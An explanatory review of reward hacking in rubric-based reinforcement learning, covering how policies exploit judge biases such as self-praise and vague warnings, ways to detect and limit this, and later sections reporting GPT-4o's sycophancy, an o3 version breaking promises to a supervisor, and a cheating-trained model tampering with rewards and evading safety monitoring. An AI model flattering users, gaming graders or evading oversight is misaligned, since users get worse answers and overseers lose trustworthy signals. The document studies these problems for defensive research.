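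### What makes a bias easy to amplify

Once hacking started, the planted feature usually spread fast, becoming at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps. The exception was the three-part format on VerInstruct, which spread slowly. Wang and colleagues thought this format might be hard for the policy to write. When they asked the untrained model to produce each feature directly, it succeeded 100% of the time for certain words, 99% for a warm tone, 95% for self-praise and only 66% for the format.

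A larger bonus didn't speed up the format's spread. With bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, the format took about 140 steps each time to go from 20% to 30% of answers. This fits the idea that the policy's skill limited the spread, since a policy can't earn a bonus of any size for a format it often fails to write. But this is a single exception, and it may have another cause. Instruction-following tasks often specify a layout, so a rigid three-part answer may break the user's instructions and lose points on the clean score.

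Self-praise took the longest to appear but did the most damage on the benchmarks closest to the training tasks. HealthBench training without a planted bias raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. On a test of instruction following, the policy scored 33.3 after VerInstruct training without a planted bias and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bias.

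A general benchmark could have hidden the problem. On Arena-Hard, where a model judges the answers, the VerInstruct policy with the self-praise bias scored 10.5, while the policy without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge rewarded some of the same habits.

Self-praise also appears when nobody plants a bias for it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy whose answers increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. The judge sometimes gave these answers high scores. After 600 steps, all eight answers to a prompt got full rubric credit in 41.2% of groups, so the scores no longer distinguished between answers in those groups.

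### The two settings without hacking

No hacking appeared with the warm tone on VerInstruct or the three-part format on HealthBench, and the full reward and the clean score stayed close together in both runs. Wang and colleagues think the reason is that the policy almost never produced these features. A reply to a formatting instruction rarely ends with warm wishes, and a medical answer rarely has a rigid three-part structure.

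GRPO compares answers within a group, which makes this explanation plausible. If one answer in a thousand has a feature, a group of 16 has about a 1.6% chance of including it. In the other groups, no answer gets the bonus, so the update can't reinforce the feature. But this may only delay hacking, because each rare success makes the feature slightly more likely. Wang and colleagues think the policy might still have found both biases with much longer training, which they didn't test.

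The warm tone took hold faster than any other bias on HealthBench but never took hold on VerInstruct, although the bonus was the same. The danger of a bias therefore depends on both the judge and what the policy already tends to write for the training prompts. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicts which pattern a policy will exploit first by multiplying how often the starting policy writes each pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. In all 12 of the paper's main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest product.

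## Auditing the rater and limiting exploitation

Lyu and colleagues call this product a pattern's exposure. It depends only on the starting policy and the judge, so a developer can measure it before training begins.

### Before training: which flaw will the policy find first?

A sample of answers to the training prompts shows what share of them contain the pattern, *p*, and a test of the judge gives its false-positive rate for that pattern, FPR. With *N* answers in each training step, the expected number of undeserved rewards per step is

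$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

Suppose each step has 256 replies to the parent of the feverish two-year-old, and two patterns can lead the judge to credit a reply for a warning sign it doesn't name. One is a vague line such as "get help if you're worried". The other is a closing claim that the reply has covered every warning sign, when it has named none.

| Pattern | Share of replies | False-positive rate | Undeserved rewards per step |
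|---|---|---|---|
| Vague line | 10% | 50% | 12.8 |
| False claim | 0.5% | 90% | 1.2 |

Testing the judge alone would make the false claim look like the worse flaw. But the vague line gets about 11 times as many rewards, so the policy will probably exploit it first.

Lyu and colleagues tested this with 14 kinds of empty answer, including stray punctuation, gibberish and bare claims of correctness. Seven judges checked answers to maths problems against a reference answer. The researchers measured each judge's false-positive rates on 471 problems and sampled 4,000 answers from the starting policy, about 5% of what one training run generates. Of the 36 main runs, 12 led to exploitation. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern with the highest false-positive rate came first in 6 and the one the policy produced most often came first in 2.

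Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate alone in predicting whether the policy will exploit a pattern at all. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, exposure scored 0.974 in the main comparison and the false-positive rate scored 0.937.

All the exploitation occurred on hard prompts, which the starting policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. The 12 runs on easy prompts had none. The way GRPO calculates advantages probably explains this. If the judge accepts a share *q* of a group's answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of

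$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard prompts and 64% of answers to easy ones. An accepted answer therefore had an advantage of 2.0 on a hard prompt and 0.75 on an easy one, so training reinforces the same trick much more strongly when honest answers rarely succeed. Rubrics presumably carry the same risk when few answers really meet a heavily weighted criterion.

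Fixing only the most exposed flaw may not help for long. In two runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy then exploited another pattern, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure also doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. In six later runs with just two planted patterns, the policy always exploited the one with the higher exposure first. But in three of the four runs where the judge accepted the other pattern more often, that pattern had taken over by step 300. A developer should therefore fix any pattern that the judge accepts readily and the policy sometimes writes, even if another has a higher exposure.

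These results come from one small, 1.5-billion-parameter policy on maths problems with whole-number answers. Lyu and colleagues also had to plant the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on examples of them, because it originally produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Ordinary faults in open-ended writing, such as vague warnings, occur without planting. But they didn't test rubric criteria, and a developer can only measure the exposure of patterns that somebody has thought to look for.

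### During training: checks with a reference judge

Occasional checks with a reference judge add little to the cost of judging. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a medical training run produced about a million answers, and the researchers checked 300 prompts every 25 updates, or 5,400 answers by update 450. If a reference judge costs 20 times as much per answer as the training judge, roughly the price gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini, these checks add about 11% to the cost. A panel of three such judges would add about a third.

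The warning sign of exploitation is a reference score that falls while the training reward rises. A gap between the two alone may only mean that the reference judge is stricter, and one low score may be noise. Lyu and colleagues counted exploitation only when it appeared at two checks in a row, which is a sensible rule here too.

The reference judge should also compare some answers without the rubric, to catch faults that the rubric leaves out.

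### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, a check that needs no other judge. It measures how far the policy has learned to write from the prompt alone as it would if it also saw the rubric.

At each check, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric included in its instructions. The developer then has the same policy calculate how probable each answer is with the rubric and without it. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y* written with the rubric, the gap is the average difference per token:

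$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big]$$

Suppose a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap is log(0.40/0.50), or −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to −0.11. A gap of zero would mean seeing the rubric no longer makes a difference.

The gap could reveal exploitation because a policy that is shown the rubric tries to meet it as written, and meeting the rubric may differ from fooling the judge. If training starts to favor tricks that work only on the judge, answers written for the rubric should stop becoming more probable.

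In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the reference panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97. Two measures that both rise early in training can easily be highly correlated, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 updates of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, the training reward did not indicate when the panel's score peaked. The same pattern appeared with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

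An error of up to 100 updates is large when quality peaks around update 200, as it did on HealthBench in the weak-judge medical run. The gap also doesn't show which criteria the policy is exploiting or what the rubric omits. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end of medical training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers. It is most useful as a low-compute signal between checks with a reference judge.

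### An agent that reads the logs

A developer who suspects exploitation needs to know when it began, so that they can restart training from an earlier version. Wang and colleagues built CHERRL to plant known biases in a judge, and they also built an agent to find when exploitation began. The agent is a language model that can read samples from the training logs, run analyses in Python and keep track of its hypotheses. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not to which part of a score came from the planted bias.

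The agent usually compares early and late answers, guesses what the policy is exploiting, and measures how common that feature is at steps in between. It then searches more closely around the point where the feature starts to spread. Wang and colleagues tested it on the six CHERRL runs with hacking and compared it with a general coding agent, Claude Code, and a simpler monitor that examined a fixed set of steps one at a time:

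| Detector | Runs missed | Total error in dating the start | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHERRL agent, using Qwen3.5-plus | 0 of 6 | 120 steps | $0.05 |
| Claude Code, using Qwen3.5-plus | 0 of 6 | 198 steps | $0.06 |
| Claude Code, using Claude Opus | 0 of 6 | 274 steps | $1.56 |
| Fixed monitor | 3 of 6 | 217 steps, in the three it caught | Under $0.01 |

The three-part format accounted for 82 steps, most of the agent's error. It spread so gradually that any date within a 142-step range was defensible. In each of the other five runs, the agent was within 16 steps.

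The agent was less reliable at identifying the cause. In the run with a bias toward a warm tone, it dated the start of the hacking to within 7 steps but attributed it to padding with commentary about the answer. All six runs contained hacking, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent read the logs after training finished, and each run had only one planted bias, which left obvious traces in the text. An ordinary judge's biases are likely to be subtler and to overlap.

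A person can follow the same method. Reading answers from the middle of training is important because an earlier version of the agent, which mostly compared the first and last steps, put the start of one exploit at step 631 instead of 116.

### Rubric Dropout

Yang and colleagues introduced Rubric Dropout in August 2026 to make a rubric harder to exploit without rewriting it. At each training step, a program randomly ignores some of a prompt's criteria, usually 30% or 50%, but always keeps at least three. It computes the weighted sum from the remaining criteria and makes a new selection the next time the prompt comes up. If the judge already marks all the criteria in one request, the method requires changing one line of code and adds no judgments.

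Suppose a policy learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary, which earns credit for "well organized" on every prompt. If each training step uses only half the criteria, the summary earns that credit only about half the time. An answer that is better on many criteria will still beat the others under almost any selection of them.

The selection, called a mask, has to be the same for every answer in a group. In the earlier fever example, reply A names a warning sign, gives the dose by weight and avoids aspirin. Reply B does the same but leaves out the dose, and both are too long. If the mask for A dropped the warning sign and the mask for B dropped the dose, A would score 0.84 and B would score 0.86. B would rank higher despite being worse on one criterion and better on none. A shared mask prevents this, because A meets every criterion that B meets.

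A short calculation shows where dropout has the most effect. Let *u* be an answer's lead over its group's average before GRPO rescales it, and let *d*_k be the part of that lead that comes from criterion *k*. If each criterion has an independent chance *f* of being ignored, then

$$\text{average lead} = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k d_k^2$$

Dropout shrinks every answer's average lead by the same proportion, but GRPO's rescaling largely cancels this, leaving the added randomness. Suppose two answers each lead by 1 point, one from a single criterion and the other from ten criteria worth 0.1 each. With *f* at 0.5, the standard deviation of the lead is 0.50 for the first answer and 0.16 for the second. Training therefore gets a noisier signal about answers that depend on one criterion. Yang and colleagues present this as the intuition behind the method and don't claim to have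 shown that it explains the results.

They tested dropout on policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, again with GPT-4o-mini giving the reward and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. The table shows Claude's scores for the largest policy, which had peaked and then fallen when training used the full rubric:

| Criteria ignored | HealthBench Hard, best | HealthBench Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, best | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
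|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Late in training, dropout raised the average by up to 7 points on ResearchQA and up to 3 points on HealthBench Hard, where the largest gain came with the 4-billion-parameter policy. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts did not reflect the improvement. At step 600, it judged 88% to 90% of the ResearchQA criteria met with or without dropout, while Claude judged 46% met without dropout and 53% met with half the criteria dropped during training.

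Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the largest policy fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with dropout ignoring half the criteria. The advantage lasted when Yang and colleagues extended these runs to two full passes through the data, so dropout did more than delay the same collapse by a few hundred steps.

Ignoring 60% of the medical criteria gave a slightly worse late average than ignoring none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. Yang and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method Tyagi and colleagues proposed, which gives more weight to criteria that currently distinguish between answers. It did slightly worse than the ordinary reward, and they suspect that it puts more pressure on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

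Repeated criteria weaken dropout. If two criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears only 25% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together. It raised the late averages by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across the three sizes and two subjects.

Nearly all of these results come from one training run per setting, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Ordinary dropout can also leave out the criterion that matters most. For the feverish child, a developer might want to keep the warning-sign criterion in every selection, an option that Yang and colleagues suggest but didn't test. Dropout doesn't help with a bias that affects every criterion. If a judge favors confident answers on all of them, a confident tone raises the score whichever criteria remain.

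### Early stopping or a stronger judge?

The results in the table above are a good argument for simply stopping early. A developer who kept the best version from the ResearchQA run without dropout would have a policy scoring 67.5%, about 10 points above the late average with dropout. The best version with dropout scored only about 2 points higher than that. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores inflates all the peaks a little, but not by 10 points. Dropout is more useful when a developer can't check often enough to find the peak, or wants to continue training for other reasons.

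Early stopping can't recover the gains that training with a better judge would have produced. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, stopping the weak-judge run at its best HealthBench score would have given 0.293, while the policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316. The strong-judge policy's gain over the original model was about 29% larger than the weak-judge policy's best gain.

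### Penalties and repairs

Early stopping and a stronger judge both leave the rubric's gaps in place. Penalties can easily close some of them when the developer knows what the policy is doing wrong. While training a model to follow instructions at Meta, He and colleagues saw it add claims that its response was perfect and met every requirement. They added two criteria to every rubric: the response had to be free of odd additions, such as lengthy self-evaluation, and it had to be complete, with no sentence cut off at the end.

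They report that this fully solved the problem, but they give only examples, not measurements. Their reward made the penalties unusually strong, because an answer got nothing unless it met every criterion. In a weighted sum over 28 equal criteria, failing one of the two penalty criteria would lose the answer less than 4% of the maximum reward, and the policy might gain more than that by fooling the judge on the others. A penalty therefore has to be larger than the reward the policy can gain from the fault.

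Penalties like these come after somebody has seen the fault. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find faults before training. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a model has written from the prompt alone, then repeats these steps:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and states what is wrong with it.
2. The judge marks the answer. The attack goes ahead only if the answer gets full marks.
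3. A second judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the fault is real and serious.
4. A repair model changes the rubric. The change stands only if the bad answer now fails and a reviewer model approves.

Suppose the attacker's reply to the parent names trouble breathing as a warning sign, says to dose by weight, stays brief and avoids aspirin, but advises waiting until morning if the child struggles to breathe. It would get full marks on the four-criterion fever rubric. The repaired rubric might require the reply to say that trouble breathing needs immediate help.

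The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without a change. *Rubricon* uses a similar attack, but RubricArmor checks each fault and each repair separately.

On nine sets of answer pairs, many of them about maths or code, a judge picked the better answer 77.1% of the time with the repaired rubrics, 70.1% with the original rubrics and 74.0% with the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults without writing an answer that contained them.

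The researchers then used the rubrics to train three small policies. RubricArmor beat the best competing method by 0.3 to 1.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length. It also had the highest average on HealthBench Hard for all three policies, although the training used only general requests. These gains suggest that the rubrics were better but are weak evidence about reward hacking. Training lasted only about 47 updates (2,000 prompts, three passes, 128 prompts per update), while the policy in the dropout experiments didn't peak on HealthBench Hard until about step 240. The researchers also didn't track a reference score to see whether quality eventually fell.

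| Measure | Added cost | Evidence that it limits exploitation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Occasional reference judgments | Good, since it avoids a decline that several runs measured | Gives up any later improvement |
| Stronger judge | Higher price for every judgment | Good in medicine and science | Follows an incomplete rubric |
| Rubric Dropout | Almost none | Fairly good, but mostly single runs | Slows the decline without stopping it |
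| Penalty criteria | A little writing and a few more judgments | Examples only in Meta's case | Somebody has to notice the fault |
| RubricArmor | Several model calls per prompt, once | Indirect, from short training runs | The models may confirm false faults or miss real ones |

The measures address different problems, so a developer can combine them. It makes sense to fix the rubric first, because every later check that uses it will share its gaps. Updating the rubric during training can then catch faults that appear only as the policy learns.

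### A checklist

**Before training**

1. Compare the judge's verdicts with experts' on real answers, and count the unmet criteria that it accepts.
2. Sample a few thousand answers from the starting policy, including answers to hard prompts. Estimate the exposure of every suspicious pattern, and fix the judge or rubric where it is high.
3. Have a model write bad answers that get full marks. Ask an expert to review the repairs, especially for criteria about safety.
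4. Add penalties for faults in the sampled answers, and check that each costs more than the fault can earn.
5. Set aside test prompts and a reference judge that will never supply a reward. Decide in advance what drop in its score will stop training.

**During training**

6. If using Rubric Dropout, start with 30% to 50% of the criteria and use one mask per group.
7. Check the policy with the reference judge every 20 to 25 updates, both with and without the rubric, and record the length of the answers.
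8. Track the self-internalization gap between these checks if reference judgments are too expensive to run often.
9. Read high-scoring answers from the beginning, middle and latest part of the run, or have an agent search the logs.

**When the reference score falls twice in a row while the reward rises**

10. Stop the run and find out what the policy is exploiting and when it began.
11. Fix the judge or the rubric, then restart from a version saved before that point.
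12. Before using the final policy, have experts compare its answers with the original model's without knowing which is which.

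## What a model learns about its grader

Training on ratings can change how a model behaves on tasks that nobody rated. Even if a judge rates only medical answers, training on those ratings changes parameters that the model also uses for everything else.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began rolling it back three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

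The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change looked good alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

A small change in the weight given to user feedback can make training favor flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 0.1 lower than a plain one, while user feedback scores it 0.3 higher. If user feedback makes up 10% of the reward, the flattering reply scores 0.06 lower overall. At 30%, it scores 0.02 higher. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the real weights, and because it changed several things at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much user feedback contributed.

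OpenAI's automated tests mostly looked good before release, and a small group of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as the new reward. A parent who reads "You're doing everything right" may click thumbs-up long before finding out whether the advice was any good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

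OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but none of its release tests measured it. The company has since added such tests and committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behavior.

### Does the model work out what gets rewarded?

A model can learn to flatter without learning who is rating it. It could also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. The grader is whatever produces the score, such as a judge, a reward model or a set of tests.

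*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number. A stray block of data next to the request revealed a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

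Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model that always skips difficult tests may only have a narrow habit. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker can behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards good behavior. Reading a model's written reasoning helps only sometimes, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. In about 5% of the Claude Opus 4.8 training episodes it sampled, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in the model's internal activity although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

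Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the model's beliefs and watched what happened to its behavior:

1. A language model wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, set in a world where the grader rewards code with single quotation marks and users prefer double ones.
2. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents.
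3. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks, where either kind of quotation mark works.

The grader gap is the difference between the copies:

$$\text{grader gap} = R(\text{grader: single, users: double}) - R(\text{grader: double, users: single})$$

Here *R* is the share of answers with single quotation marks. If the first copy uses them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points and the model leans toward the grader. A negative gap would mean it leans toward users.

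The documents have to describe the two parties as disagreeing, because a model may otherwise assume that they agree. In an early experiment, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European law required a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, since a capable model might suspect a test.

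They applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different points in one training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more often with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices in conflicts among the other three changed much less, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to authority. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

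Another test had more at stake than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Taught the reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
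| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to deceive. Learning from documents that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behavior, even though the company's leadership in those documents wanted the task finished at any cost. The same pattern appeared on a second test, about falsifying reports to a regulator.

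### What the design can and cannot show

The researchers varied only the documents, so the comparison between copies is causal. One set of documents might still have been more convincing than another, which could distort a single gap but wouldn't explain why the gap grew between the early and late versions.

The researchers also tried the method on models whose leanings they knew. It correctly identified models trained to please the grader or the leadership. A model trained to please users gave the expected result on short tasks but leaned slightly toward the grader on the other three tests. The method also identified two models that another organization, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 86 points on one coding habit, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 had an average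 gap of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

However, the o3 trend comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The versions had no safety training, so the results don't describe the released o3. The documents also described a grader for code with checkable results, and a model trained with rubrics may learn something different about the judge, or nothing.

The trend may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reported an attempted replication with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that such a result is hard to interpret, because they had to revise their own documents many times before the method worked reliably. The simplest reading is still that Olmo's training didn't produce the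 tendency. One positive run and one negative run are too few to show how common it is.

### Why variety might favor reward-seeking

Several recent papers borrow mathematics from evolutionary biology to predict which traits spread during training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, arrive at the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes a population. Its main term is

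$$\text{change in how common a trait is} \;\propto\; \text{Cov}(\text{trait}, \text{advantage})$$

The covariance is positive when answers with the trait tend to score above average. Suppose four replies to the parent of the feverish two-year-old have advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and only the first two open with a compliment. The covariance is about 0.35, so training makes compliments more common even if no criterion mentions them. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking, and their estimates closely tracked what happened in models trained with GRPO.

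A trait's starting frequency matters as well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes predicting how behaviors change from how common they are before reinforcement learning and how much the reward favors them. This is close to the exposure measure that predicts which flaw in a judge a policy will exploit first. Beam's developers also predicted how fast the reward itself would rise:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$$

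*R* is the average reward, σ_R is the spread of rewards within a group, and κη is a constant fitted to a single run. Across 318 runs, the predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79.

In December 2026 van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common, which Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) calls Trait Selection Decomposition. The paper predicts that if developers spread the same amount of computing over more varied tasks, training will favor strategies that work on all of them, such as seeking reward.

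Training on more kinds of task can favor reward-seeking over task-specific tricks, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a policy has a separate trick for each kind of task, and reward-seeking starts out a thousand times rarer than any of them. Each update raises the odds of whatever earned the reward by 1%. After 1,000 updates on one kind of task, that task's trick and reward-seeking have both grown about 21,000-fold, so the trick is still a thousand times more common. If the 1,000 updates are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each trick gets 100 updates and grows 2.7-fold. Reward-seeking gets all 1,000 and ends up about eight times as common as any single trick.

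An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gave a similar result. Enough variety in the tasks could make reward-seeking dominate, no matter how rare it was at the start. One comment on *Physics of RL* adds that this happens only if what the model learns on one kind of task carries over to the others.

The argument also applies to good behavior, since honestly trying to help works on most tasks too. If graders always rewarded what developers intended, helpfulness and reward-seeking would earn the same reward, and training would favor neither. Reward-seeking gains an advantage only where graders reward something else. Rubrics could affect this in both directions. They let developers add medicine, law and fiction to training, which increases variety, but they also bring in judges that make more mistakes than a unit test on a simple function.

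### Does cheating spread to other misconduct?

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models to imitate more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating on small tasks, such as writing poems or simple functions. The models then cheated in new settings and preferred graders who knew less. One of them, GPT-4.1, also gave harmful answers unrelated to grading, including advice to poison a husband.

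Those models copied examples of cheating, but in real training a model learns to cheat because cheating is rewarded. In a November 2025 study, Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's production training. The model learned to cheat and also began to fake good behavior, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage code. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat but not when it worked as an agent.

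The researchers found three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The last remedy, called inoculation prompting, didn't stop the cheating but stopped most of the spread, probably because a model that cheats with permission isn't learning to break rules. Højmark and colleagues consider inoculation prompting only a partial remedy, because it can still lead to unwanted behavior in other settings.

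Anthropic tried a more extreme version in August 2026. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a large model, "Hacker-Opus", on 80 production environments that they knew a model could cheat. In simulations, Hacker-Opus launched unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. But the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research or attempts to gain reward beyond the current task.

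*Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Hacker-Opus was no worse than the ordinary model on tests that didn't involve hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, but gave in when the prompt mentioned grading and the grader was clearly visible. This is reassuring about ordinary conversations but less so about agents, since many of the tasks companies give them include tests or other visible checks.

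Hacker-Opus was a deliberate worst case, but its tasks were taken from real training. ITmedia's *Anthropic strengthens safety measures after Claude "deviation" cases* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a review in which Anthropic found cheating, broken tasks or wrong settings in more than 10% of the environments it was using. Earlier in the year the company had undone three days of training on another model after seeing signs of reward hacking.

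Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan tested them in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* (2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. So heavy use of reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce a model that cheats habitually. But a reward-seeking model that recognized the test would also have a low cheating rate.

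### Would ratings have the same effect?

Most of this evidence comes from code, where a model can cheat outright by editing the tests. The Astral Codex Ten essay cites John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, as distinguishing automated graders, which can be hacked, from graders that apply a rubric, which can only be flattered or gently manipulated. A model may correctly learn that people are more like rubric graders, which would make its misbehavior toward them subtler.

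The essay also discusses the blogger Nostalgebraist, who separates reflexes from planned behavior. In this view, reflexes such as a clickbait writing style carry over from training to ordinary use, but elaborate plans to beat a grader mostly don't, because they have no purpose when nothing is graded. Neither idea has been tested directly, but both fit the behavior that training on ratings has produced so far. GPT-4o's flattery reached ordinary users, and the rubric-trained policies in earlier sections learned to write long answers, needless disclaimers and self-praise. If this view is right, training on ratings is more likely to produce a model that habitually overstates its work than one that attacks a computer network.

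Good behavior learned in one area may also carry over to others. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* describes an experiment in which OpenAI added a small share of conversations that trained honesty, fairness and similar traits. The model improved on 44 of 53 outside benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests of deception and reward hacking. These results give developers who use rubrics a reason to include honesty criteria even on tasks where dishonesty would do little harm.

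### Paying for an honest report

OpenAI has also tried to separate the reward for honesty from the reward for the task. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 answer a request, then write a confession saying whether it had followed its instructions. A judge scored the confession only for honesty, and that score had no effect on the reward for the answer.

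Suppose a model suggests a dose without asking the child's weight, though its instructions tell it never to do so. The answer might still fool its judge and earn a high reward. The model can then earn a second reward by admitting the mistake, without lowering the first. The method relies on telling the truth being the easiest way to get a good confession score, which is plausible when the alternative is to invent a consistent cover story.

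When the model broke rules in its answers, it often admitted this in the confession, and training improved its honesty modestly. But a confession reveals misconduct without preventing it. A model also can't confess to an error it hasn't noticed, which limits self-rating in the same way.

### Can people inspect the objective?

Supporters of rubrics can fairly reply that GPT-4o's problem came from a reward nobody could read, and that a reviewer who found "agrees with the user" in a rubric could delete it. OpenAI's ARGO method exposed a similar preference in a reward model.

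The evidence supports this as it applies to the developer's request, but a weak judge can still reward answers that don't meet the criteria. We also can't tell from a sound objective why a model follows it. With a rubric that rewarded keeping promises, the late version of o3 might have looked almost as honest as a model that kept its promises regardless of who was grading. OpenAI's written rule against sycophancy didn't prevent it in April 2025 because OpenAI had no test of whether the model obeyed the rule.

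Written criteria might even make reward-seeking easier. The o3 experiments worked because models changed their behavior after training on documents about what a grader rewards. A company that publishes its rubrics may later train a model on web pages that describe them. It could filter those pages out. It could also keep the rubrics secret, but then outsiders couldn't criticize them.

Developers therefore need to inspect the rubric and also run tests in which the grader disagrees with them. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the grader gap could be an early warning during training, though they haven't tested this. For the parent's question, a developer could teach one copy of the policy that the judges reward reassurance while doctors want warning signs, teach another copy the reverse, and check whether each copy's replies follow the judges' preference or the doctors'.
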